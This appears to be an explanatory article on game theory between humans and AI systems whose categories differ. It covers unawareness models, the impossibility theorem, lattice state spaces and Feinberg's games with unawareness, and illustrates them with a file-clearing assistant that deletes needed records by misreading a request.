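# Strategic interaction between humans and AI agents that divide the world into different categories

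## What it means for two players to divide the world differently

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard models give every player the same list of ways things might be and the same set of actions and labels. Real players often don't share such a description of their situation. An engineer and a client can look at the same building and sort its parts into different categories, and a person who gives instructions to an AI system may be dealing with categories that nobody chose or wrote down. Each side then predicts the other using a wrong picture of what the other sees. In this field, an ontology is the set of objects, properties and distinctions that an agent uses to describe the world. The question is how well players can predict and instruct one another when their ontologies differ.

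### The usual tools

Suppose a person tells a software assistant to clear out the old files on a computer. The person sorts files into needed and not needed. The assistant sorts them into recently opened and stale. The computer holds 100 files:

| | Recently opened | Stale |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 30 files, such as a contract under negotiation | 10 files, all tax records that nobody has opened since filing |
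| Not needed | 20 files, such as yesterday's lunch menu | 40 files, such as installers for long-gone programs |

The person wants the bottom row deleted, but the assistant, following the request exactly as it understood it, deletes the right-hand column. This removes forty pieces of junk and leaves twenty others, and it also deletes the tax records.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as consisting of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff (or utility) for each player, which is a number assigned to every combination of actions. Suppose the person gains 1 for every unneeded file removed and loses 10 for every needed one. The person expected a payoff of 60, but the actual payoff is 40 − 100 = −60.

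For any one file, the four cells of the table are the states. A state space is the set of descriptions of how things might be, as a player or a modeller conceives them, with each description complete for the purpose at hand. An event is a set of states, so "the file is needed" is the top row. A partition divides the state space into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out, and game theorists use partitions to represent what a player can tell apart. If Π(w) is the group that contains the true state w, the player knows an event E when all of Π(w) lies inside E. An assistant that can see only when someone last opened a file has the two columns as its groups. Neither column lies inside the top row, so this assistant never knows that a file is needed. It can still have a belief, which is a probability for each state. Because 10 of the 50 stale files are needed, the correct probability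 that a stale file is needed is 20%.

A best reply is an action with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's action is a best reply to what the others actually do. Suppose the person can also add a list of folders to spare, which lowers the payoff by 5 because of the extra trouble. Against an assistant that sorted by need, the plain request would earn 60 and the list 55. Against the assistant on this computer, the plain request earns −60 and the list 35. The plain request is therefore the best reply to what the person believes, but much worse than the list against the actual assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example of the same failure. Ann and Bob get 2 each if they coordinate on one option, 1 each if they coordinate on the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Ann is certain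 that Bob will take the poorer option, and Bob is certain that Ann will take the better one. Each chooses the best reply to that belief, and both get nothing.

Ann and Bob at least agree about which game they are in. Most of the theory takes that agreement for granted, and many of its ideas depend on it, including common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest and says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew this, and her angry look had told him that she knew. By saying it aloud he makes sure that she knows that he knows, but only if he knows she will take his words as he means them. The request to clear out old files doesn't meet that condition, and neither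 party has any reason to notice. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) points out that logics for reasoning about several agents have always implicitly assumed that all agents interpret every statement the same way.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The assistant's deletions could have any of four causes, which are easy to run together because the same 50 files vanish in each case.

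The assistant may have no notion of "needed" at all. Game theorists call this unawareness, and Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception as opposed to a lack of information. Somebody who faces an ordinary risk can list the relevant possibilities and put probabilities on them. Somebody who is unaware can't complete the list. Nor is unawareness the same as giving a possibility probability zero. A player who gives zero to "this file is needed" is certain that the file is junk and would bet heavily on it. Schipper (2011), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that a player is unaware of an event exactly when the player's choices treat both the event and its negation as null, which roughly means that payoffs attached to either one make no difference to what the player picks. (Nobody could run this test by describing the bet aloud, since the description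 would supply the missing idea.)

Both sides can have such gaps at once. In Schipper's example, a firm's shares stand at $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share but has never thought of an innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows what the other is missing, but neither suspects that they are missing anything themselves. A single shared state space cannot represent such people, so modeling them requires a special formal theory.

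The assistant may instead have plenty of concepts but group things differently from the person. Its grouping might be coarser. If the person distinguishes tax records, contracts and installers while the assistant distinguishes only documents and programs, each of the assistant's groups consists of one or more of the person's. The person can then express anything the assistant can, but the assistant has no way to express "keep the tax records and drop the contracts". (Economists who model players with coarse groupings use the term "analogy class" for a group of situations that a player treats as one when predicting what others will do.) In the table above, the two groupings cross, so neither is coarser. Needed files appear in both columns and stale files in both rows, so no instruction that uses only one player's categories picks out what the other has in mind.

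Two players can also differ in their latent variables, the quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Say the person and the assistant both predict that no one will open the tax records this month. The person thinks so because the tax office seldom audits anyone. The assistant thinks so because it computes an activity score for each file, and the score for these is close to zero. The person's explanation is a reason to keep the records and the assistant's is a reason to delete them, but no amount of checking the assistant's forecasts would have exposed the problem, because the two forecasts would match for years. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies the general case in which two agents assign the same probability to every observation while their models contain different latent variables. The paper connects this case with the philosopher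 W. V. Quine's point that models with radically different internal structures can make identical predictions. It also proves when one agent's latent variables must be a function of the other's, a result that belongs to the theory of translation between sets of concepts.

Finally, the assistant may understand need, and even know which files the person needs, but still take the word "old" to mean "unopened for a long time". The players then share an ontology but interpret a word differently. Halpern and Kets model this by giving each player a private interpretation, so that a word p can pick out one event for player i and another for player j. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022) uses the example of a weather report. Ann and Bob both accept that the air temperature is extreme, but they may mean different sets of temperatures by "extreme", and their agreement on the sentence hides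 any such difference.

Such mismatches are common in requests to AI systems. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) discusses a request to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person wanted less text and bolder shapes, but the system produced bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable interpretations. If the person then complains that the result is too childish, they have to guess whether the fault lies in the colours, the lettering, the pictures or the amount of text. The paper also cautions that describing how a system interprets a task gives a useful model of its behaviour without implying that it has human-like concepts. The same caution applies to the file-clearing assistant.

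The remedy depends on the cause. If the misunderstanding was only about a word, the human can clear it up by saying "I meant the ones I no longer need." If the assistant has no concept of need, the same clarification may achieve nothing, or the assistant may attach "need" to the closest concept it has, which is whether something was opened recently.

### Ordinary disagreements

Players with identical concepts can also disagree, because they have different information, assign different probabilities, or want different things. Game theory has long had tools for these cases.

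An assistant might have the concept of need and share the person's payoffs, but be unable to see which files are needed. It expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 from deleting each stale file, so it leaves the file alone or asks. It would delete the file only if the chance of need were below one in eleven. Ignorance makes this assistant cautious, whereas the assistant in the example deleted 50 files without hesitation. If it underestimated the chance of need at 5%, it would delete the files too, and its behavior would look the same as that of an assistant without the concept. But it could raise its estimate after complaints about lost records, which an assistant without the concept couldn't do because it has no such estimate. An assistant with different preferences, such as one that cares only about free disk space, might know that the person needs the tax records and delete them anyway.

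The new cases, in which the players' categories don't match, can largely be rewritten as these old ones. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that all uncertainty about the structure of a game can be rewritten as uncertainty about payoffs. *Games with Unawareness* (2020) gives a natural way of mapping games whose players are unaware of some actions onto games of ordinary incomplete information. But the rewritten game allows more outcomes as equilibria than the original does, so the translation loses predictive power.

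Halpern and Kets reach a similar verdict about ambiguous words. They start from the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that players who begin with the same probabilities can't end up with common knowledge that their current probabilities for some event differ. The theorem's conclusion easily fails when words are ambiguous. The person and the assistant can look at yesterday's lunch menu, agree on every fact about it and assign the same probability to every state, yet the person is sure that the file is "old" and the assistant is sure that it isn't. A modeller can always reproduce such a case without ambiguity by giving the players different starting probabilities, but some differences in starting probabilities match no difference in interpretation. A model that attributes every disagreement to different starting beliefs therefore allows disagreements that differences of meaning alone couldn't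 produce, which seems a good reason to keep the categories explicit.

### Misreading an intention

Misreading an intention means inferring a goal from an action while using the wrong model of how the actor sees the situation. This can happen even when the reasoning is otherwise flawless and nobody has lied.

In an invented example, a person starts out 95% sure that an assistant is trying to help and 5% sure that it is indifferent to what people need. The person assumes that a helpful assistant would sort files by need and delete a tax record perhaps once in a hundred times, while an indifferent one would do so half the time. After finding a tax record gone, the person applies Bayes' rule and becomes 72% sure that the assistant is indifferent. In the correct model, a helpful assistant sorts files by when they were last opened and deletes unopened tax records every time. The same rule then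 gives a 97% probability that the assistant is helpful, a reversal that doesn't require unusual assumptions.

The assistant will delete every tax record that nobody has opened. A more forgiving person might see that it deleted a quarter of the needed files and two thirds of the junk, and conclude that it means well but makes random mistakes. This is also a misreading, and perhaps a worse one to act on, because that person would expect most of the tax records to survive next time.

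The assistant misreads the person just as badly. It infers from the request that the person wants to delete any file that nobody has opened recently. The person then restores the tax records from a backup, opens them to check that they are intact, and complains. The assistant now classes those files as recently opened, so it can explain the complaint by assuming that the person has started using them again. It will keep these files but delete next year's tax records once nobody has opened them for a while.

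Players can misread each other even when neither lacks a concept. In an example from *Games with Unawareness*, Alice and Bob both know every action in their game, but Alice wrongly thinks Bob has never thought of her third action. She works out what he would do in the smaller game she thinks he sees, and plays her third action in the hope of a payoff of 4. Bob knows all of this and responds accordingly. Alice ends up with 0 and Bob with 1, whereas the only Nash equilibrium of the full game would have given them 2 each.

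Wentworth and Lorell think that real categories usually converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search through every conceivable way of dividing up the world, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found much more variety. They asked 1,799 people to judge similarity, half of them about animals (such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch) and half about American politicians. People who were asked the same question twice repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. The researchers estimated from the patterns of answers that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning are in use.

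That estimate probably overstates the trouble for everyday talk, since two people can disagree about what a finch resembles and still point at the same birds. Marti and colleagues' finding about expected agreement is more relevant to misreading. Participants guessed how many others would give the same answer, and the guess stayed near two thirds across most of the range, even for answers that almost nobody shared. People who expect that much agreement have little reason to look for a mismatch, and even less when their categories largely overlap. The person and the assistant agree on 70 of the 100 files, so spot checks that fell only among those 70 would find nothing wrong.

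## Modelling possibilities a player cannot conceive of

An assistant with no notion of need is hard to represent in a standard model. If its information groups are the two columns of the table, the assistant never knows that a file is needed. Because this is true in every state, it also knows that it doesn't know. The model therefore describes an assistant that has considered whether a file is needed and can't tell, whereas this assistant is supposed to be unable to consider the question.

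K(E) is the set of states in which a player knows E, and ¬K(E) is the set of all other states. In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed that players are unaware of E when they don't know E and don't know that they don't know it. In symbols, the state lies in both ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E). If the information groups form a partition, no state lies in both, because players always know what they don't know.

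The partition may be the problem. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) retells an old story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson, who hears a dog and knows it barked if it barks, but never thinks of barking if it stays silent. Suppose there are two states. In the barking state, Watson considers only that state possible, and in the silent state he considers both possible. These sets of possible states overlap, so they don't form a partition. In the silent state, Watson doesn't know that the dog barked. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he hasn't ruled out the barking state, in which he would know. He therefore meets the definition of being unaware of the barking.

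The problem appears when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. The event "Watson is unaware of the barking" consists of the silent state alone, and Watson never knows this event, as it should be. But "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware" is true in both states, and Watson knows anything that is true in both states. So he knows that he doesn't know that he is unaware, and by the definition he is aware of his own unawareness. He can therefore think about his failure to think about barking, even though he can't think about barking.

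### The impossibility theorem

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that no adjustment of the information groups will help. Let Ω be the whole state space, ∅ the empty event, and U(E) the set of states in which a player is unaware of E. Their conditions, in the form that Holliday gives them, are these:

- **Plausibility:** if you are unaware of E, you don't know E, and you don't know that you don't know E. So U(E) lies inside both ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E).
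- **KU introspection:** nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event E. So K(U(E)) = ∅.
- **AU introspection:** if you are unaware of E, you are unaware of being unaware of it. So U(E) lies inside U(U(E)).
- **Necessitation:** everybody always knows a tautology. So K(Ω) = Ω.

Each of them sounds harmless. Now suppose that in some state w a player is unaware of E.

1. By AU introspection, the player is also unaware of U(E).
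2. Plausibility applies to every event, so apply it to U(E). In w, the player doesn't know that they don't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, nobody knows U(E) in any state. "The player doesn't know U(E)" is therefore true everywhere, which makes it the event Ω.
4. By necessitation, the player knows Ω in w. So the player does know that they don't know U(E), which contradicts step 2.

There is no such state w, and nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof is U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. A second version of the theorem drops necessitation and requires only that whoever knows an event also knows everything it implies. In that version, a player who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

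Between steps 3 and 4, the proof assumes that an event is only a set of states, though it assumes nothing about where knowledge comes from, such as partitions. If an event is only a set of states, then "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking" and "it is raining or it isn't" are the same event, because both hold in every state. Anybody can know the second, but it seems that only somebody with the idea of barking could know the first. A model of unawareness therefore has to distinguish them.

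### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006), in *Interactive Unawareness*, keep them apart by using many state spaces instead of one. The spaces form a lattice, meaning that some are richer than others and that any two have a least rich space above both and a richest space below both. A richer space describes situations with a larger vocabulary. With the two propositions from the file example, whether a file is needed and whether anyone has opened it recently, there are four spaces and nine states:

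| Vocabulary of the space | States |
|---|---|
| Need and opening | needed and opened; needed and stale; junk and opened; junk and stale |
| Need only | needed; junk |
| Opening only | opened; stale |
| Neither | one blank state |

Projections map each space to the poorer ones by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. "Needed and stale" projects to "needed" in one middle space and to "stale" in the other, and both project to the blank state. The result doesn't depend on which intermediate spaces the projection passes through.

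An event consists of a set of states in one space and every richer state that projects into that set. "The file is needed" therefore contains "needed", "needed and opened", and "needed and stale". Its negation contains "junk", the only other state in the same space, and the two richer states that project to it. The remaining three states (opened, stale and blank) belong to neither event. In those states the file is neither needed nor unneeded, because their vocabulary has no terms for need.

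Knowledge works as before, except that the states a player considers possible may lie in a poorer space than the true state. Suppose the true state is "needed and stale", but the assistant can think only about opening and considers only "stale" possible. This state lies inside the event "the file is stale", so the assistant knows that the file is stale. It doesn't know that the file is needed. It also doesn't know that it doesn't know this, because "the assistant doesn't know that the file is needed" is an event about need. That event contains only the six states in the top space and the need-only space, so it doesn't include "stale". The assistant is therefore unaware of need by the same definition that failed with Watson.

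Further conditions keep a player's views coherent from one space to the next. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in the working version of *Interactive Unawareness*, require that when a state is described in a poorer vocabulary, the player learns nothing new and keeps all the knowledge that vocabulary can still express. Players have limited vocabularies but make no errors of logic. What they know is always true, and they know that they know it.

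The impossibility proof now fails at its last step. "The assistant doesn't know that it is unaware of need" is still true wherever it can be stated, but it can be stated only in the six states that have a vocabulary for need. There it is equivalent to the tautology "the file is needed or it isn't", which a player in this model knows exactly when the player is aware of need. Heifetz and colleagues count all three unawareness conditions as satisfied. Holliday objects that the model satisfies KU introspection only in spirit, because it has a separate contradiction for each vocabulary where the theorem has a single impossible event. The objection is formally correct, but the model works because it has these separate contradictions.

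In this model, a player who is aware of an event is also aware of its negation and of everything else that the same vocabulary can express. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) makes this precise by building each space out of a sub-language, and shows that a player is aware of a sentence exactly when the player is aware of every basic proposition in it. This is a strong idealisation, because it implies that a chess player who can say where each piece stands is already aware of every possible position, including one that is about to surprise them.

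### Trade when each side misses something

The lattice is useful when there are several players, because one player can think about another who has a still smaller vocabulary. In the earlier example, the owner foresees a possible lawsuit and the buyer foresees a possible innovation. In the 2004 version, the firm is worth 100 talers, the innovation would add 10 and the lawsuit would subtract 10. The buyer offers 100. The buyer thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110, so buying can't lose money. The owner thinks it is worth 90 or 100, so selling can't lose money either.

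Each also has to explain why the other agrees to trade. The buyer believes that the owner has never thought of the innovation, and the lawsuit doesn't occur to the buyer. The buyer therefore assumes that the owner reasons within the blank space, where the firm is worth exactly 100 and the owner is indifferent to selling. The owner thinks of the buyer in the same way. Both are willing to trade at 100 in every state of every space, so their willingness is common knowledge, yet each strictly prefers to trade.

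An ordinary model can't produce this. If willingness to trade at 100 were common knowledge, the true state would belong to a set of states in which both players are willing to trade and consider only states in that set possible. Players in an ordinary model never know anything false, so they always consider the actual state possible. The buyer's willingness therefore implies that the firm is worth at least 100 in every state of the set, and the owner's implies that it is worth at most 100. The firm must then be worth exactly 100 in all of them, so neither player can expect a gain. In the lattice, the buyer considers only a projection of the actual state, and the firm's value can differ between the two. If the lawsuit is real and there is no innovation, the firm is worth 90, but it is worth 100 in the corresponding state in the buyer's space.

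*Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) adds probabilities to the example. The firm is now worth $100 with high sales and $80 with low sales. The innovation adds $20 and the lawsuit subtracts $20. High sales, the innovation and the lawsuit each have a 50% chance. The buyer is unaware of the lawsuit and expects the firm to be worth $100, while the owner is unaware of the innovation and expects $80. Each is certain that the other expects $90. At a price of $90, both expect to gain $10, though anyone aware of both the innovation and the lawsuit would value the firm at $90 and see no gain for either side.

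These beliefs come from a common prior, a single set of starting probabilities from which both players' beliefs follow once each accounts for their own information and vocabulary. A common prior normally rules out speculative trade, but it doesn't here. One no-trade result still holds in finite models where the common prior gives positive weight to every set of beliefs a player might hold. In these models, the players can't have common certainty that one of them expects the asset to be worth at most some amount while the other expects it to be worth at least some strictly larger amount. Common certainty is common knowledge with "assigns probability one" in place of "knows". The players can therefore be commonly certain that both are willing to trade, but not that both expect to strictly gain.

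The example stays just inside this limit. Buyer and owner both expect to gain, but each thinks the other is indifferent. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that an arbitrarily small transaction fee rules out speculative trade. With a fee of $1 on each side, the buyer expects the owner to refuse $90. The buyer might still offer $91, which would leave an expected gain of $8. But the owner, who thinks the buyer values the firm at $90, would then see an offer that a buyer with that valuation would not make. The theorem excludes a deal in which each side can fully explain the other's consent, but it does not force the owner to turn down this offer.

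Players who are simply deluded face no such limit. If each of two players is always certain of a different state, they can bet against each other with common certainty that both expect to win, even if they share a prior. People with limited vocabularies go wrong only about matters outside those vocabularies, and the common prior still links their beliefs about everything they can both describe. For the same reason, Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior can't agree to disagree still holds for events that everyone is aware of.

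### Is it only probability zero?

Schipper reports a referee's suspicion that unawareness may be "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief". After all, a buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit and a buyer who is sure there won't be one will offer the same price.

A question can distinguish a buyer who gives a lawsuit probability zero from one who has never thought of it. Suppose a solicitor reads the same printed checklist to every client, and one item is whether the firm might face a lawsuit. Because every client hears it, the question carries no information about this firm. The first buyer says "no" and offers $100 as before. The second may now decide that there is a 10% chance of losing $20, and offer $98. Bayes' rule can't explain this change, because it never raises a probability from zero and the buyer has received no evidence.

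Probability zero seems to misdescribe a buyer who hadn't considered the matter, even if we assume that the buyer also gave zero probability to hearing the question. That assumption allows the buyer's belief to change on hearing it, because Bayes' rule puts no limits on belief after an event of probability zero. But it also implies that the buyer should have been ready, beforehand, to bet at any odds that no such question would come.

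Schipper's test for unawareness, which checks whether both an event and its negation are null, can use three long contracts that differ in one clause. The buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit in the first contract, and the seller bears it in the second. In the third, the seller bears it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers both to the third. Someone indifferent among all three would have to assign probability zero to both the lawsuit and its absence, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to one. Similarly, in the 2007 model, an event outside a player's vocabulary has no probability for that player, and only a player who is aware of an event can assign it probability zero.

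The objection still has some force. Schipper shows that a modeller can combine all the states of the lattice into one large space and find probabilities on it that reproduce an unaware player's choices exactly. These probabilities assign zero to every state the player doesn't reason about, including both the states with a lawsuit and the states without one. So they can't be the player's own degrees of belief, and Schipper calls them an artificial construct of the modeller. The contract test also reveals very little if reading the clause makes the buyer think of lawsuits.

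### Rival models

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic (1988) predates the theorem and avoids it in a different way. It keeps a single set of states but makes players aware or unaware of particular sentences. A player implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the states they consider possible, and explicitly knows it only if they are also aware of it. Watson implicitly knows "I don't know that I am unaware of the barking", because it is true in every state. But the sentence mentions barking, which he is unaware of when the dog is silent, so he doesn't explicitly know it.

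This approach is very flexible. It can represent a player who is aware of "A and B" but not of "B and A", so it can capture errors in logic as well as unawareness. However, the modeller has to supply the list of sentences, and the model doesn't explain why those sentences are on it. Heifetz and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 2004, that economists would rather work with sets of states than with logical syntax. The approaches are more similar than they look, since Halpern proved in 2001 that one class of awareness structures is equivalent to a single-player forerunner of the lattice.

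Holliday's model returns to a single space of events but allows incomplete states. Watson's story then has three possibilities: the dog barks, the dog is silent, and a coarser one that leaves the matter open. When the dog barks, Watson is aware of all three, and when it is silent, he is aware only of the coarse one. To be aware of an event, a player must be able to divide every possibility they have in mind according to whether the event happens. When the dog is silent, Watson can't divide the coarse possibility this way, so he is unaware of the barking. Events in this model obey ordinary logic, which makes it easier to add probabilities to the model. In the lattice, by contrast, "E or F" doesn't always follow from E, because F may use vocabulary that E lacks.

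Holliday avoids the impossibility theorem by weakening the second half of plausibility so that it no longer applies when "the player doesn't know E" is true everywhere. Watson does know the trivial event Ω. An analyst can describe Ω as "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking", but Watson needn't think of it in those terms, just as a student can be familiar with a number without being familiar with every other number it could be calculated from.

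Holliday has a second argument, which I find harder to resist, against defining unawareness through knowledge in the first place.

 

Modica and Rustichini define a person as unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. Suppose an investor is certain that a firm is profitable, when in fact it is losing money and hiding the losses by fraud. The investor doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and doesn't know that they don't know. The definition therefore classes the investor as unaware of the firm's profitability, which is absurd, since they think about it all the time. The investor may instead be unaware of the type of fraud, which could explain their confidence. The example is a problem for the 2006 lattice, which uses this definition, but not for the 2007 version, in which players are aware of an event whenever their beliefs are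 defined on a space rich enough to express it, even if those beliefs are false.

### Suspecting that something is missing

In all these models, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing. But people often suspect that they have overlooked something, and this awareness of unawareness needs separate treatment. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo added quantifiers to awareness logic so that a player can know the sentence "there is something I am unaware of". A player can be aware of this sentence without being aware of the missing thing, because the sentence doesn't name it. An assistant could therefore believe that files have some important property it has never considered, without any idea that the property is whether they are needed.

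Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that players can't deduce that they are unaware of something when unawareness means leaving out part of the game. In the paper's model, a player has a reduced version of the game in mind and believes whatever is true throughout that version. Players are aware of everything in that version, so they always believe that they are aware of everything.

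Grant and Quiggin therefore turn to two kinds of induction. In the first, which draws on the past, a statement has inductive support if the player believes that it was true at some earlier time and doesn't believe that it was ever false. Anyone who has been surprised knows that they were once missing something, so they have grounds to think that they still are. The second half of this rule is more doubtful than it looks, because a player who has discovered nothing since their last move will believe, judging by what they are now aware of, that they were missing nothing then. The other kind of induction draws on other people. A player who can see that everyone else has overlooked something has grounds to suspect that they have overlooked something of their own.

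The second kind stops the trade when applied to the sale of the firm. The buyer can see that the owner has overlooked something that makes selling a mistake. By symmetry, the buyer may have overlooked something that makes buying a mistake, and the owner may know what it is. A buyer who follows the rule "don't trade when this suspicion has inductive support" makes no offer, and an owner who follows it refuses any offer. Both suspicions are correct in this example. Grant and Quiggin deny that the rule would forbid all trade, because when both sides can see a mutual benefit, there is usually no reason to expect that full awareness would remove it.

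Induction can also support confidence. If players have always seen relevant possibilities several moves ahead, they may assume they fully understand a game that will end within that many moves. Grant and Quiggin express this as a threshold rule, under which players assume they have missed nothing relevant once the rest of the game is simple enough. They accept that the rule can't guarantee against surprises, and they leave the threshold to be set by experience. Another difficulty is that players measure the complexity of the game as they see it, so a player who has overlooked a great deal will think the game is simple.

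## Games in which each player sees a different game

A buyer who has overlooked a lawsuit still has to decide what to offer for the firm, and the right offer depends on what the seller will accept. To predict such choices, we need to know what each player can conceive of, and also which game each player thinks they are in, which game they think the others are in, and so on.

One payoff table can't show both what each player sees and what each thinks the others see, so game theorists write down several. Yossi Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* labels each table by the chain of people whose view it describes. G(A) is the game Alice sees, G(AB) is the game she thinks Bob sees, and G(ABA) is the game she thinks he thinks she sees. Each of these is an ordinary game, and the theory consists of the rules that connect them.

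The main rule is that if Alice thinks Bob is aware of an action or a player, she is aware of it too. G(AB) can therefore contain nothing that is missing from G(A), and G(ABA) can contain nothing that is missing from G(AB). For example, Alice can't believe that Bob is worrying about a lawsuit without thinking of a lawsuit herself. But she can still be wrong about Bob. She may think he has missed an action he knows well, or that he knows one he has never heard of.

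Three further rules are mostly technical. Everyone who appears in a game has a view of it, and nobody else does. If Alice attributes a view to Bob, she also thinks he knows that it is his view. If she has overlooked a player, the payoffs she sees must be ones that some action by that player could actually produce. Feinberg proves that under these rules, the situation seen from any view is also a game that obeys them. The players can therefore reason about one another in the same way that the modeller reasons about them.

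### A secret that isn't secret

Feinberg's first example is the earlier case of Alice's third action. Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is a2 against b1, which gives each player 2. Alice has no reason to play a1, because randomising between a2 and a3 in the right proportions gives her more on average whatever Bob does. Once a1 is eliminated, Bob likewise gets more on average from the right mix of b1 and b3 than from b2, whatever Alice does. Once b2 is also eliminated, a2 always gives Alice more than a3, and Bob's best reply to a2 is b1.

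Alice and Bob both know the whole table, but Alice believes Bob doesn't know about a3. She might believe this because Bob is new to the job and a record of past games wouldn't have shown him a3, which the equilibrium never uses. So G(A) is the full table and G(AB) is the table without its bottom row. By the main rule, the game for every longer chain that starts with Alice's view of Bob must also leave out the bottom row. Bob knows that Alice sees the full table and that she thinks he doesn't.

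1. Without the bottom row, the game has a second equilibrium in which Alice plays a1 and Bob plays b2, for 3 each. Both prefer it to a2 against b1, so Alice expects Bob to play b2.
2. Against b2, a1 would pay her 3 but a3 pays her 4. She chooses a3.
3. Bob follows her reasoning and expects a3. His best reply is b3, which pays him 1 instead of 0.
4. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1.

Alice could not have done worse anywhere in the table, and both players get less than in any equilibrium of either version of the game. To find the cause, we can vary what Bob knows and what Alice thinks he knows:

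| Has Bob heard of a3? | Does Alice think he has? | Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | a3, b2 | 4, 0 |
| Yes | No | a3, b3 | 0, 1 |
| Yes | Yes, and this is common knowledge | a2, b1 | 2, 2 |

The last two cases differ only in what Alice believes Bob has thought of and in what Bob knows about that belief. The players know the same actions and payoffs in both cases, and each chooses a best reply. Bob would gain by telling Alice that he knows about a3, if she believed him. If they played again, his choice of b3 would reveal this anyway, because nobody who saw only the top two rows would choose it.

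Alice's false belief makes the loss possible but not inevitable. The old equilibrium, a2 against b1, is still an equilibrium of the smaller table. If Alice had expected Bob to play b1, she would have played a2, and her mistake about him would have done no harm. She loses only if she also expects Bob to aim for the better of the two equilibria. Feinberg shows that, in general, any equilibrium of the true game survives if everybody is aware of all its actions, everybody thinks everybody is aware of them, and so on.

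### Nine rounds of cooperation

The same kind of error can help both players. Feinberg's second example is a prisoner's dilemma that Alice and Bob play ten times. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Standard theory predicts that both will defect in every round and end up with 0. They defect in the tenth round because there is no later round in which cooperation could be rewarded. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

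Now suppose each player knows about defection but thinks the other has never thought of it. Each also expects the first defection to reveal the whole game to both of them, after which both will defect until the end. If Alice first defects in round k, she expects 2 for each of the k − 1 rounds before it, 3 in that round and 0 afterwards, for a total of 2k + 1. Her best choice is k = 10, which she expects to give her 21. Bob makes the same calculation. They cooperate for nine rounds, then both defect in the tenth, which surprises them both, and each gets 18.

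Both players earn less when they have slightly more insight into each other. Suppose Alice realises that Bob has thought of defecting, but believes that he thinks she hasn't. She expects him to defect in round ten, so she plans to defect in round nine, for an expected payoff of 19. Bob reasons the same way, so they cooperate for only eight rounds. Each further layer of insight removes another round of cooperation, and after nine layers in total none is left.

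In both examples, a player underestimates what the other has thought of. In the one-shot game, Alice is tempted to surprise Bob at once with an action she thinks he hasn't thought of. In the repeated game, a surprise would end a profitable arrangement, so each player waits until the last round. The second result depends heavily on what the players expect after a defection. If Alice thought Bob would keep cooperating after seeing her defect, she would have no reason to wait.

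### When views change during the game

A player's view can also widen during a game, and other players may try to prevent this. In Feinberg's third example, Alice bakes goods for Bob's coffee shop. A Monday delivery costs her 4, and Bob pays 5 for goods he values at 7, so she gains 1 and he gains 2. A Tuesday delivery costs her 2, and Bob pays 2 for goods he values at 3, so she gains 0 and he gains 1. Under the contract, if something unforeseen prevents a Monday delivery, Bob must still pay the full 5 on Tuesday.

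On Monday morning Bob sees roadworks that give any delivery an even chance of failing and ruining the goods. Alice hasn't thought of roadworks. If Bob phones her, she will invoke the clause and deliver on Tuesday, which gives her 3 and him −2. If he says nothing, she will bake as usual. Either the goods arrive and Alice gets 1 and Bob 2, or she has to bake twice and they get −1 and −2. Both get 0 on average, so Bob doesn't phone. He can work this out only by predicting what Alice will do in the smaller game she has in mind. But his own game leaves out Alice's employee Carol, who lives near the roadworks and texts Alice about them, so Alice delivers on Tuesday and Bob loses 2.

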